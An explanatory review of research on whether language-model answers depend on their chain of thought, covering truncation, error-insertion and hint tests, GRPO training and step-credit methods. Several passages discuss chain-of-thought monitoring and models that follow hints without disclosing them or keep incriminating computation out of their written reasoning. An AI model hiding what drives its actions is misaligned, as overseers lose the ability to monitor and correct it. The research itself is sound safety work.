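# Rewarding chain-of-thought steps for their causal effect on the final answer

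## What does it mean for an answer to depend on the reasoning before it?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each new token can depend on all the text before it. A chain of thought is the reasoning text a model writes before its final answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) showed in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* that a few worked examples in the prompt lead a sufficiently large model to write its own intermediate steps, and that its accuracy on arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic problems rises when it does. Developers have since moved beyond prompting and used reinforcement learning to train "reasoning models" to write long chains of thought before they answer or act.

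A model can write out reasoning and then give an answer that it would have given anyway. Researchers have tried to prevent this through training. They delete, truncate or corrupt reasoning steps, check whether the answer changes, and use the result as a training signal. This tests the reasoning's causal importance, which is how much the model's answer changes when someone alters a reasoning step or the whole chain.

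### Answers that come first

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that although a model samples its reasoning before its answer, the reasoning does not necessarily cause the answer. They called reasoning "post-hoc" if the model generates it when the conclusion is already fixed.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for such early conclusions inside five small instruction-tuned models. They recorded each model's internal activations at the last token before the reasoning began, and trained a linear probe (a simple classifier based on one direction in the activations) to predict the final yes-or-no answer. On three tasks, about anachronisms, social situations and sports, the probe scored above 0.9 in 14 of 15 combinations of model and task, where 0.5 is guessing and 1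 is perfect. They then pushed the activations along the probe's direction while the model wrote. This often flipped the answer, in most cases far more often than random pushes of equal size did. Under this intervention, one model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and answered accordingly.

Results differed on the fourth task, logical deduction, where probe scores ranged from 0.69 to 0.88. Writing out the reasoning also helped most on this task, raising one model's accuracy from 65.4% to 89.6%. This is what we would expect if the models work out the answer in the text when they have to. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) reports early decisions in reasoning models too. A probe could predict whether the model would call an external tool, in some cases before the model had produced any reasoning tokens.

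Probes in the middle of a chain are harder to interpret. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) probed a model just before it named a wrong candidate on a synthetic puzzle. They could read off the name about to appear 96.6% of the time, but the final answer only 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected by chance. A successful probe can therefore reflect the next few words rather than a settled decision, although in another model, with a different task and probe, the final answer was easier to read than the upcoming name. This is less of a concern for Cox and colleagues, who probed before the model had written any reasoning and also intervened.

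### Two paths from question to answer

A question can influence a model's answer along two paths. In the mediated path, the question influences the reasoning, which in turn influences the answer. In the direct path, the question influences the answer without going through the reasoning. Only the mediated path makes the reasoning text informative about how the answer arose. Both paths are open in an ordinary transformer (the architecture behind nearly all current language models), because the tokens of the answer can draw on the question as well as on the reasoning. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) point out in *Faithfulness as Information Flow* that a chain of thought can look plausible and even correlate with the answer while the influence that mattered bypassed it.

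*Making Reasoning Matter* (Paul, West and colleagues, 2024) separates the two using a method from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics. For example, the question "Is Poseidon similar to the god Vulcan?" comes with the reasoning that Poseidon is the god of the sea and Vulcan the god of fire, so they differ. When Neptune replaces Vulcan in the question, the reasoning is that both are gods of the sea. $Y_{ij}$ is the model's output on question $i$ with reasoning $j$, where 0 is the Vulcan version and 1 the Neptune version.

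$$\text{direct effect} = \mathbb{E}[Y_{00} - Y_{10}], \qquad \text{indirect effect} = \mathbb{E}[Y_{00} - Y_{01}]$$

The direct effect is the change in $Y$ when the question changes and the reasoning stays the same. The indirect effect is the change in $Y$ when the Vulcan question stays the same but the Neptune reasoning replaces the original reasoning. Paul and colleagues score $Y$ by whether the answer is right for the original question, so a large indirect effect means that the model followed the reasoning it was given. A model that used only the direct path would still answer "no" about Vulcan, whatever reasoning it was given.

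How much the reasoning affects the answer depends partly on how hard the question is. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains that information in a transformer moves in one direction through a fixed number of layers, so a result from a late layer can reach an early one only if the model writes it down as a token. A long enough series of dependent steps must therefore pass through the chain of thought, which serves as working memory. The model can answer an easy question without writing out any steps.

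### The four tests of 2023

Lanham and colleagues tested experimentally whether a model's answer depends on the reasoning before it. They used an assistant with 175 billion parameters and eight multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they sampled 100 chains of thought, averaging about four sentences each, then asked for the single most likely answer and recorded the probability of each option. One question stated that 30% of Huhulians own a television and that 24% of those own at least four, and asked what share of all Huhulians own at least four. The model multiplied 0.24 by 0.3 and chose option D, 7.2%.

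Early answering, also called the truncation test, means cutting the chain after zero sentences, one, two and so on, and having the model answer at each cut. If the answer at an early cut matches the answer after the full chain, the remaining sentences did not change it.

In the error-insertion test, also called adding mistakes, another model rewrote one sentence so that it contained an error. The original model then continued from that sentence and answered. In the television example, the error changed 24% to 20%. The model then reached 6%, which was not among the options, and chose C, 4.67%. This is a regenerated intervention because the model writes everything after the altered step again. A static intervention would have left the later sentences as they were.

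The filler-token test replaced the whole chain of thought with dots, varying their number, to check whether the chain helps merely by giving the model more tokens over which to compute. In the paraphrase test, a model that could not see the question reworded the opening sentences of the chain, and the original model continued from there. If the benefit came from information hidden in the exact phrasing, rewording should have removed that benefit.

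Lanham and colleagues summarised the results of their truncation and error insertion tests as an "area over the curve". It is 0 when the answer never changes, and it grows as the answer changes more often and at later points in the chain.

| Benchmark | Truncation | Error insertion | Accuracy without chain (%) | Accuracy with chain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 |
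| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68 | 71 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71 | 66 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59 | 63 |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82 | 84 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88 | 90 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 |

The chain changed the final answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA but less than 10% of the time on the three science benchmarks. Dependence was only loosely related to how much the chain improved accuracy. On LogiQA, the chain raised accuracy by about one point, yet dependence was the second highest of all the benchmarks. Filler tokens did not improve accuracy, and paraphrased chains did about as well as the originals, which counts against both of the alternative explanations. On seven of the eight benchmarks, a model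 with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than the one with 175 billion. On addition problems, dependence fell as models grew and as the sums became easier.

These findings come from one family of 2023 models writing a few sentences at a time, and the numbers are now out of date, but the tests are still in use. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) applied truncation and error insertion to models that split a question into subquestions, and *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) uses all four tests.

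Removing a chain and corrupting it can give different results, however. When Cox and colleagues replaced the chain with dots, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. When they substituted a misleading chain on the anachronism task, where reasoning added little to accuracy, more than half of the answers flipped in every model. A model may not need its own reasoning but still follow bad reasoning that someone supplies. An unchanged answer is also ambiguous, because a model may rebuild a deleted step from what it already knows, as Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*.

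### Dependence, sufficiency, correctness, disclosure

Writers on this subject often use "faithful" for several properties, and reasoning can have some of them without the others. Dependence means that the answer changes when the reasoning changes. Sufficiency means that a reader can derive the answer from the reasoning. Correctness means that the steps are true and follow from each other. Disclosure means that the reasoning mentions whatever influenced the answer.

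The television problem shows that whether an answer depends on the reasoning is a separate question from whether the reasoning is correct, sufficient or fully disclosed. After the planted error, the model followed its text to option C, so its answer depended on incorrect reasoning. The original calculation is correct and sufficient, since anyone can get from it to 7.2%, but if the model would have picked D with the whole chain deleted, its answer did not depend on the chain. An answer can also depend on insufficient reasoning: deleting a vague plan may change the model's answer even though no outsider could get from the plan to any option. If the prompt had mentioned a professor who favours option B, and the model had produced a derivation of B without mentioning the professor, the answer might depend heavily on that derivation even though the derivation failed to disclose the professor's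 role.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, define dependence and sufficiency using a question $q$, reasoning $t$ and answer $y$. Dependence is absent when $y$ is independent of $t$ given $q$, meaning that the reasoning makes no difference to the answer once the question is known. Sufficiency holds when $y$ is independent of $q$ given $t$, so the reasoning already contains everything the question could tell us about the answer. To test sufficiency, they remove the stated answer from the chain and ask a second model to predict it, with and without the question. They call this measure permissive because a chain can pass with steps missing.

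Terminology varies between papers. Jia and colleagues call dependence "necessity". They use "completeness" for the condition that the question adds no information about the answer once the reasoning is known, and reserve "sufficiency" for chains that leave little uncertainty about the answer.

### The hint test

Truncating or corrupting a chain of thought cannot reveal what it leaves out, so disclosure has to be tested separately. In the hint test, a researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question, then asks again with a hint that points to an option the model didn't choose. The researcher counts only the cases where the model switches to the hinted option, since the hint evidently affected those answers. Hint acknowledgment is the share of those cases in which the hint's influence is disclosed in the chain of thought.

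Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. One hint cited a Stanford professor, one claimed that the model had chosen the option in an earlier conversation, and another said the answer came from unauthorised access to the answer key. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. It was lowest for the earlier-conversation hint (35.5%) and highest for the unauthorised-access hint (79.4%). Earlier work had reported 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young got 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, but used more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgment, so figures from different studies are hard to compare. The rate also depends on whether one checks the reasoning, the visible answer or both. In Young's companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026),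 neither acknowledged the hint in 11.8% of the cases in which models had followed it.

A low score does not show that the reasoning had no effect on the answer. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) took chains that models had written under a hint without mentioning it, and placed them after the original question with the hint removed. With the professor hint, this raised the probability of the hinted option in every small model and dataset they tried. The hint had worked partly through the text, by changing the argument. Their automated judge was poor at recognising mentions of the hint, but two other checks on whether the reasoning mattered led to the same conclusion when they kept only chains with no hint words. Training a model to depend on its reasoning will therefore not necessarily make it disclose what influenced its answer.

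### Why readers of reasoning want dependence

Korbak and colleagues propose that automated monitors read a model's chain of thought and flag signs of intended misbehaviour before the model acts. They argue that this could work because models need to reason in text on hard tasks and may tend to do so on easier ones, though they consider this tendency less robust than the need.

If a model's action doesn't depend on its written reasoning, a harmless-looking chain is weak evidence that the action is harmless, and repairing a faulty step gives no reason to expect a better answer. Dependence alone is not enough, because a model can rely on its written reasoning and still keep the incriminating part of its computation in its activations. A reader also cannot check a chain that is too vague to follow. Yu and colleagues therefore also ask for sufficiency.

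This question has become more pressing as models get better at answering without a chain of thought. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) notes that this improvement in recent frontier models already casts doubt on the future of monitoring. The paper treats it as an especially acute failure when a chain omits the information needed to predict the model's behaviour, because improving the monitor cannot make up for the omission.

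### The training methods in plain words

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts a model's parameters to make each next token in a set of example texts more probable. Here each example contains a question, some reasoning and an answer, often written by a larger model. The training error on the answer falls whether the model learns to predict it from the reasoning or directly from the question.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) works with pairs. Given a preferred text $w$ and a rejected text $l$ for the same prompt, it minimises

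$$-\log \sigma\big(f(w) - f(l)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $f$ measures how much more probable the model makes a text than a frozen reference copy does. The preferred text gains probability relative to the rejected one, and the reference copy keeps the model from drifting too far. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the method as a way to learn from preferences without reinforcement learning, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits it with simpler and more stable training. What the model learns depends entirely on how someone chose the pairs.

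In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses and receives a score for each. An outcome reward is a score based only on whether the final answer is correct. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to one question and compares them. In the version *AgentMath* (2025) describes, a response's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose two of eight responses are correct and earn 1, and the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct response has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the correct responses more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

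Every token in a response shares the same advantage, so if the answer is right, all the reasoning before it gets the same credit, including any sentences that had no effect on the answer. But the reward in this formula can be any number, so a trainer can add a score for how much removing a step changes the answer.

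## Does ordinary training already make answers depend on the reasoning?

An outcome reward could indirectly make answers depend on the reasoning, even though it does not single out the useful steps. If a model can solve a problem only by writing out the steps, the responses that earn the reward will be those with useful steps, and training will make such steps more common. If the model can solve the problem without them, nothing in the reward keeps the steps useful.

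### Before and after reinforcement learning

Yu and colleagues measured Qwen2.5-3B, a small instruction-tuned model that had not yet been through reinforcement learning of this kind, before and after training. They chose 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of more than 100 kinds of puzzle that a program can grade, and favoured tasks that the model solved only some of the time. For each task they ran GRPO on 20,000 examples, allowing up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning and rewarding only the answer.

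Causal importance of reasoning (CIR) measures how much the answer depends on the chain. It is the average change in the probability of the original answer when the chain is cut at successive points. Sufficiency of reasoning (SR) is the share of chains that pass a test with a second model. CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR fell on 17. On 18 tasks CIR ended below 0.1, so cutting the chain barely changed the probability of the original answer.

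In some of their chains of thought, the trained models no longer worked through the problem. On a small sudoku, one model wrote only that it would deduce the missing numbers by making sure each row, column and square contained every digit once, and then answered. On futoshiki, a number puzzle with inequality signs, a Llama model's reasoning shrank to the prompt's placeholder text, "reasoning process here".

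Yu and colleagues also trained models on the same tasks with a prompt to answer immediately. On tasks where CIR and SR had both ended below 0.15, the models that reasoned were less accurate than the ones that didn't, by an average of 0.053 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the other tasks, they were more accurate by 0.18. This comparison doesn't involve truncation, so it is good independent evidence that low scores identify chains the model doesn't need.

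Outcome rewards did sometimes strengthen dependence. CIR and SR rose reliably on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. They also rose on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, where CIR went from 0.23 to 0.51, SR from 0.23 to 0.42 and accuracy from 0.11 to 0.56. But stronger dependence did not make the reasoning correct. One problem is to find the area between two V-shaped lines, which form a square with diagonals of length 3 and an area of 4.5. In the sample chain that Yu and colleagues print from the end of training, the model describes the region as a triangle with the wrong corners. The triangle's area also happens to be 4.5, so an outcome reward gives the chain full credit.

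### A few worked solutions first

The chains may have collapsed because the model could not write useful ones to begin with, so reinforcement learning had nothing to build on. Yu and colleagues tested this on eight tasks with CIR and SR near zero, including rotating matrices, counting bits and solving problems from the board game Go. They had a stronger model, o3-mini, write solutions as if teaching a student. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on the reasoning in these solutions, leaving out the final answers, and then ran the same reinforcement learning as before.

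| Expert solutions used | CIR after training | SR after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | about 0.18 to 0.28 | about 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 0.3 without expert solutions and reached roughly 0.5 to 0.63 with the larger sets. Two solutions are hardly enough to teach a model how to solve these puzzles. More likely, the model learned from them to write out every intermediate state, and reinforcement learning then strengthened this habit because it led to higher reward. CIR and SR kept rising during reinforcement learning, although they had fallen under the same reward when the model started without examples.

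### Dependence or coherence?

*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) also compared models before and after reinforcement learning, and its results look worse for outcome rewards. Its benchmark has 7,186 problems, ranging from code and mathematics to legal decisions. For each problem, OpenAI's o3 wrote a plausible but flawed argument for a wrong answer. The researchers placed this argument at the start of a model's reasoning and let the model continue.

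A model passes a problem if the planted argument changes its answer or the conclusion of its reasoning, and its responses with and without the argument are both coherent. A response is coherent if its reasoning, any explanation and its answer all support the same conclusion, or if it states what caused any change in conclusion. The score is the percentage of problems passed among those where the planted argument contradicts the model's original conclusion. Across 12 open-weight reasoning models, the average score was about 50%.

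For two families of models, the researchers could compare versions that differed mainly in their later training:

| Version | MiMo-7B (%) | Olmo-3-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59.3 | 65.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 60.1 | 61.4 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 58.7 | not tested |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 46.3 | 50.9 |

The claim that outcome rewards lower faithfulness by 10 to 14 points comes from the drops of 13.7 and 10.5 points between the table's second and last rows. The table supports a narrower claim, because reinforcement learning applied directly to the MiMo base model left the score almost unchanged. The Olmo comparison also includes a stage of direct preference optimization, which the developers' report, *Olmo 3* (2025), places between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

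The score also measures dependence less well than its name suggests. Most failures came from incoherent responses to the planted argument, and a smaller share came from the argument having no effect. In a typical "silent correction", the model drops the flawed argument and gives the right answer without mentioning the flaw. Even a model that identifies the flaw, explains it and returns to its original answer fails under the published definition, because its conclusion hasn't changed. Training for correct answers should make models better at recovering from errors, which would lower this score whether or not their answers depended on their own reasoning. Average scores were lowest on code (24%) and mathematics (28%), where a model has to undo the planted error to get the right answer. The average for legal decisions was 70%.

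### Sixteen finished models

In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about reinforcement learning. They asked 16 models to think step by step on up to six tasks. They then split each response into sentences, removed one sentence at a time, and asked the model to answer from the question and the remaining sentences. Step necessity is the share of sentences whose removal changed the answer.

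Necessity was high for o4-mini and for two models labelled DeepSeek-R1, and low for most of the others. GPT-5.4 scored 0.1% on classifying film reviews as positive or negative and 8.8% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 14.8% on the film reviews and 4.8% on GSM8K. Basu and Chakraborty concluded that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks makes steps matter, and that merely producing "thinking" tokens does not.

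The developers' own accounts contradict this. The table sets the survey's labels beside them.

| Model | Necessity, reviews (%) | Necessity, mathematics (%) | Label in the survey | Developer's account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 39.8 | 91.3 | reinforcement learning | fine-tuned on R1's outputs |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 35.6 | 92.5 | reinforcement learning | fine-tuned on R1's outputs |
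| Nemotron-Ultra | 6.4 | 88.7 | thinking tokens only | reinforcement learning |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | 53.7 | thinking tokens only | reinforcement learning |
| Grok 4 Fast, reasoning mode | 1.4 | 15.7 | thinking tokens only | reinforcement learning |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.3 | 10.9 | general-purpose | reinforcement learning |

The two "DeepSeek-R1" models are smaller Qwen and Llama models that the developers fine-tuned on 800,000 samples (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). The survey *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) confirms that they did this instead of running reinforcement learning on them.

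Several of the models with low necessity went through reinforcement learning. Basu and Chakraborty say that xAI had not disclosed how it trained Grok's reasoning mode and that they classified it by its behaviour, which makes the argument circular. However, xAI's *Grok 4 Fast* (2025) reports large-scale reinforcement learning and says that the reasoning and non-reasoning modes share one set of weights, so a difference between the modes cannot come from a difference in training. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) and *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) also describe reinforcement learning for their reasoning models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports techniques similar to those behind o3.

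A weaker claim might still hold, that a model may learn to make its answers depend on its reasoning by imitating a teacher trained with reinforcement learning. That would fit what Yu and colleagues found with o3-mini's solutions, but it would not explain why gpt-oss-120b and Grok score so low.

That leaves o4-mini as the main evidence, and its numbers look wrong. Basu and Chakraborty also showed each model the question with just one sentence of its reasoning. On film reviews, o4-mini then repeated its original answer only 1.6% of the time. There are only two possible answers and the review itself was in the prompt, so even random guessing would have matched about half the time. Most likely, many replies contained no answer the researchers' software could read, which would count as a changed answer and inflate necessity too. They did find a fault in how the software read answers about news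 topics, and correcting it lowered Claude's necessity on that task from 73% to 3.5%.

Low necessity is also hard to interpret. A model may rebuild a deleted step, or it may have written the same point twice, so that removing one sentence loses nothing. Basu and Chakraborty reply that a model with $k$ independent routes to the answer can have a necessity of at most $1/k$, so GPT-5.4's 0.1% would imply at least 1,000 routes. But the inequality implies *at most* 1,000 routes, and two complete ones would be enough to reduce necessity to zero.

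Their most useful experiment varied the task and kept the models fixed. They wrote some film reviews with a single cue ("terrible") and others with conflicting cues ("terrible acting but beautiful story"). Conflicting cues raised necessity from 3% to 35% in Claude Opus, from 8% to 28% in DeepSeek-V3.2 and from 18% to 30% in gpt-oss-120b. Each comparison is within one model, so training can't explain these differences. Errors in reading the model's answers are a less likely cause, because the model answered the same kind of question in both cases.

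### Questions the model finds hard

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, studied the role of the task more systematically. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps, introduced an error into one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue from there. In this regenerated intervention, the model could ignore the error, correct it openly, or follow it to a wrong answer, which they call error propagation.

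| Dataset | Gemma-2-9B: accuracy (%) | Gemma-2-9B: propagation (%) | Llama-3.1-8B: accuracy (%) | Llama-3.1-8B: propagation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.5 | 3.9 | 55.3 | 12.4 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 74.8 | 22.3 | 40.8 | 62.8 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) | 57.9 | 40.9 | 40.1 | 65.5 |

Errors propagated more on datasets where the model was less accurate, and more in the weaker model. The datasets differ in other ways too, so the comparison across 29 MMLU subjects, all with the same four-option format, is stronger evidence. Propagation in Gemma ranged from 7.5% on high-school psychology to 53.7% on global facts. The size of the gap between datasets is less certain, because human annotators who checked a random sample put propagation on BIG-Bench Hard at 24%, compared with 44% from the automatic labels. The order of the three datasets stayed the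 same.

Jia and Mu attribute 98.8% of the variation that their regression explains to difficulty and only 0.8% to the kind of error they planted. This overstates how much more difficulty matters. "Difficulty" in the regression is a ranking of four groups of tasks, so it includes the effect of anything else that differs between them. The kind of error also mattered much more in some cases. On multistep arithmetic, Gemma ended up with a wrong answer 64.5% of the time when the planted error was a changed number, but 18.6% of the time when it was a misleading sentence.

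High propagation may also partly reflect models deferring to text they are given, as with the misleading chains that Cox and colleagues substituted. A question about global facts may require no calculation, and a model that doesn't know the fact may accept whatever the text asserts.

A small DeepSeek-R1 model was an exception, with propagation rates of 5.1%, 2.7% and 16.8% on the three datasets, although its accuracy was lower than Gemma's on all of them. Jia and Mu suggest that reinforcement learning had taught it to check its work. However, *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) states that this model, too, had supervised fine-tuning on R1's outputs and no reinforcement learning, so if it learned to check its work, it did so by imitating R1.

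### The same model under different tests

Researchers have tested some of the same models in different ways and found widely different results. In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) corrupted a step, deleted the steps after it and examined the model's scores for the next token. They measured how much higher the correct answer scored than the highest-scoring wrong answer, and what share of that difference the intervention removed.

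| Model | Problems | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | corrupt a step, delete the rest, answer at once | the correct answer loses over 96% of its lead |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | corrupt a step, delete the rest, keep writing | 12.4% of answers become wrong |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | GSM8K | remove one sentence, ask again | 91.3% of removals change the answer |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | mathematics, including GSM8K | plant a flawed argument, keep writing | 32.6% pass *RFEval*'s test |

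The two Llama results are compatible. If the model has to answer immediately, it lacks both the correct step and everything that would have followed, so its confidence drops sharply. It usually recovers if it can keep writing, so it needs some written working to solve the problem but doesn't need that particular step to be right. The two DeepSeek results differ for a similar reason, since *RFEval* counts recovering from a planted argument against a model. Unreadable answers may also inflate the 91.3%.

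How much an answer depends on the reasoning also varies by task, even with the same model and test. On PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles, Ye and colleagues found that Gemma answered 99% of questions correctly and that corrupting its reasoning increased the correct answer's lead by about half. Gemma evidently did not need its reasoning on these puzzles and may have done better without it.

However, difficulty alone cannot explain what Yu and colleagues found. They tried expert solutions on eight puzzles that were hard for Qwen2.5-3B, and the model's answers hardly depended on its reasoning until it had seen a few solutions. Answers seem to depend on reasoning only when the model can't reach the answer directly and can write steps that help. Jia and Mu kept only questions that the model had already answered correctly in several steps, which ensured that their models could write helpful steps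 and left only difficulty to vary.

If this is right, outcome rewards should strengthen the answer's dependence on the reasoning when both conditions hold and let it weaken otherwise. The evidence comes from small models. The largest that Yu and colleagues trained had seven billion parameters, and a limit of 1,024 reasoning tokens left little room for problems that need long reasoning. There is no comparable measurement from before and after reinforcement learning for the commercial models in Basu and Chakraborty's survey.

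## How does a deleted or altered step become a training signal?

Outcome rewards strengthen the link between reasoning and answer on some tasks and let it weaken on others, so several groups have tried to train for it directly. Their methods differ in what they alter, what they measure and whether the result becomes a preference pair, an example weight, a loss term or a reward.

### One problem under several alterations

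Suppose Maya has 20 marbles, gives away 8 and then finds 5. A model writes "20 − 8 = 12" on one line, "12 + 5 = 17" on the next, and the answer, 17, on the third. The table uses invented probabilities to show what might happen when someone alters the reasoning. The last column gives the log-probability drop in nats, which is the natural logarithm of the original answer's probability before the alteration minus the natural logarithm of its probability afterwards.

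| Alteration | Reasoning the model sees | New answer | Probability of 17 | Drop (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 − 8 = 12; 12 + 5 = 17 | 17 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Truncate before line 1 | nothing | 15 | 0.30 | 1.15 |
| Truncate before line 2 | 20 − 8 = 12 | 17 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Delete line 1, keep line 2 | 12 + 5 = 17 | 17 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| Error in line 1, keep line 2 | 20 − 8 = 13; 12 + 5 = 17 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
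| Error in line 1, regenerate line 2 | 20 − 8 = 13; 13 + 5 = 18 | 18 | 0.05 | 2.94 |
| Irrelevant fact as line 1, regenerate line 2 | 6 × 7 = 42; 20 − 8 + 5 = 17 | 17 | 0.85 | 0.11 |
| Reorder the lines | 12 + 5 = 17; 20 − 8 = 12 | 17 | 0.70 | 0.31 |

Truncation measures the combined contribution of everything after the cut, while the other edits to line 1 target that line alone. A planted error gives the model a specific wrong number to follow, whereas an irrelevant fact only removes the line's information.

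Reordering keeps every line. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) prefer it in *CRoS* because truncation removes information and planted errors add false information, so a high score might reflect the changed information rather than reliance on the reasoning. This isn't very convincing as a point about measurement, since missing information can only change the answer if the model was using it. To support their argument, they placed a sentence revealing the answer at different positions in the chain. Depending on the position, the early-answering score ranged from 0.25 to 0.68, the error-insertion score from 0.36 to 0.54, and the reordering score only from 0.07 to 0.12. But the reordering score is on a different scale, and in relative terms it varied more than the error-insertion score. The early-answering score *should* depend on the position, because if the first line gives the answer, the model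 doesn't need the rest.

Reordering also misses some kinds of dependence. If a problem needs two independent sums, swapping them may change nothing even if the model relies on both. The method also skips chains of fewer than four lines, which rules out Maya's problem. For chains of four or more lines, Yu, Chen and colleagues draw two random orders that differ enough from the original. With four lines, at least three of the six pairs of lines must be reversed.

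### Keeping the later steps or writing them again

When an error changes the 12 in line 1 to 13, line 2 still reads "12 + 5 = 17". The model can copy 17 from line 2, so the static intervention doesn't change the answer and line 1 looks unimportant.

Swaroop, Nallani and colleagues (2025), in *FRIT*, measured how large this effect is. They replaced single steps with unrelated facts and counted how often the answer changed, once with the later steps regenerated and once with them kept. These are their results before any training:

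| Model and dataset | Regenerated: steps that matter (%) | Static: steps that matter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K (school mathematics) | 63.2 | 24.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 32.9 | 8.9 |
| Mistral-7B, StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions) | 83.9 | 77.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, StrategyQA | 39.6 | 47.4 |

The gap is large in arithmetic, where each line tends to repeat the result of the one before, and small or reversed on StrategyQA. Swaroop and colleagues credit the static version to Lanham and colleagues, but Lanham and colleagues' 2023 error-insertion test regenerated the later steps.

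An altered step can still contain the original answer. In *Inducing Faithfulness in Structured Reasoning via Counterfactual Sensitivity*, Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2025) give a problem in which someone has 20 dollars and spends 8. They change the line "20 − 8 = 12 dollars left" to "20 + 8 = 12 dollars left". An ordinarily fine-tuned model still answers 12, and they conclude that it ignores its reasoning. But the altered line still says 12, so the model may simply be copying it. Their own model answers 28, which means it redid the sum and rejected the number in the text. It is sensitive to the operator, but it is hard to say that it follows the written reasoning more closely than the ordinary model does.

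Regeneration has the opposite weakness. The model can correct the error or restore a deleted line and still reach 17, even if it needed the written working to get there.

Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit*, describe both weaknesses and avoid them by altering the model instead of the text. They stop the chain just before a step and record the answer the model gives at that point. They then train a copy of the model to make the step less probable, while keeping the copy's other predictions close to the original's. The step's score is the size of the resulting change in the answer's average log-probability per token.

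This training could damage the model in general. On 25 unrelated questions, the altered copies had similar accuracy whether the suppressed step scored high or low. For anyone interested in the written reasoning, a bigger limitation is that the model gives its answer before the step appears. A high score shows that the computation behind the step matters, but the model may not need to write the step down.

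### Counting changed answers or measuring probabilities

When truncating the chain of thought lowers the probability of the answer 17 from 0.95 to 0.60, the model still answers 17. The count of changed answers does not increase, even though the model has become much less certain. The drop in log-probability does measure this change, as $\ln 0.95 - \ln 0.60 \approx 0.46$ nats.

Counting answer changes also has practical problems. It requires deciding whether "17" and "17 marbles" are the same answer, which Swaroop and colleagues leave to a separate language model. They also sample answers randomly, so an answer can change by chance. Li and colleagues correct for this when they check their scores by subtracting the rate at which answers change with no intervention. Scoring the probability of a fixed answer avoids both problems, although regenerated steps still vary between samples.

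There are several ways to turn two probabilities into a number. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, subtract one from the other, which gives 0.35 here. Yu and colleagues use the Jensen-Shannon divergence for causal importance of reasoning (CIR). For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ with average $M$, it is

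$$\mathrm{JS}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, M)$$

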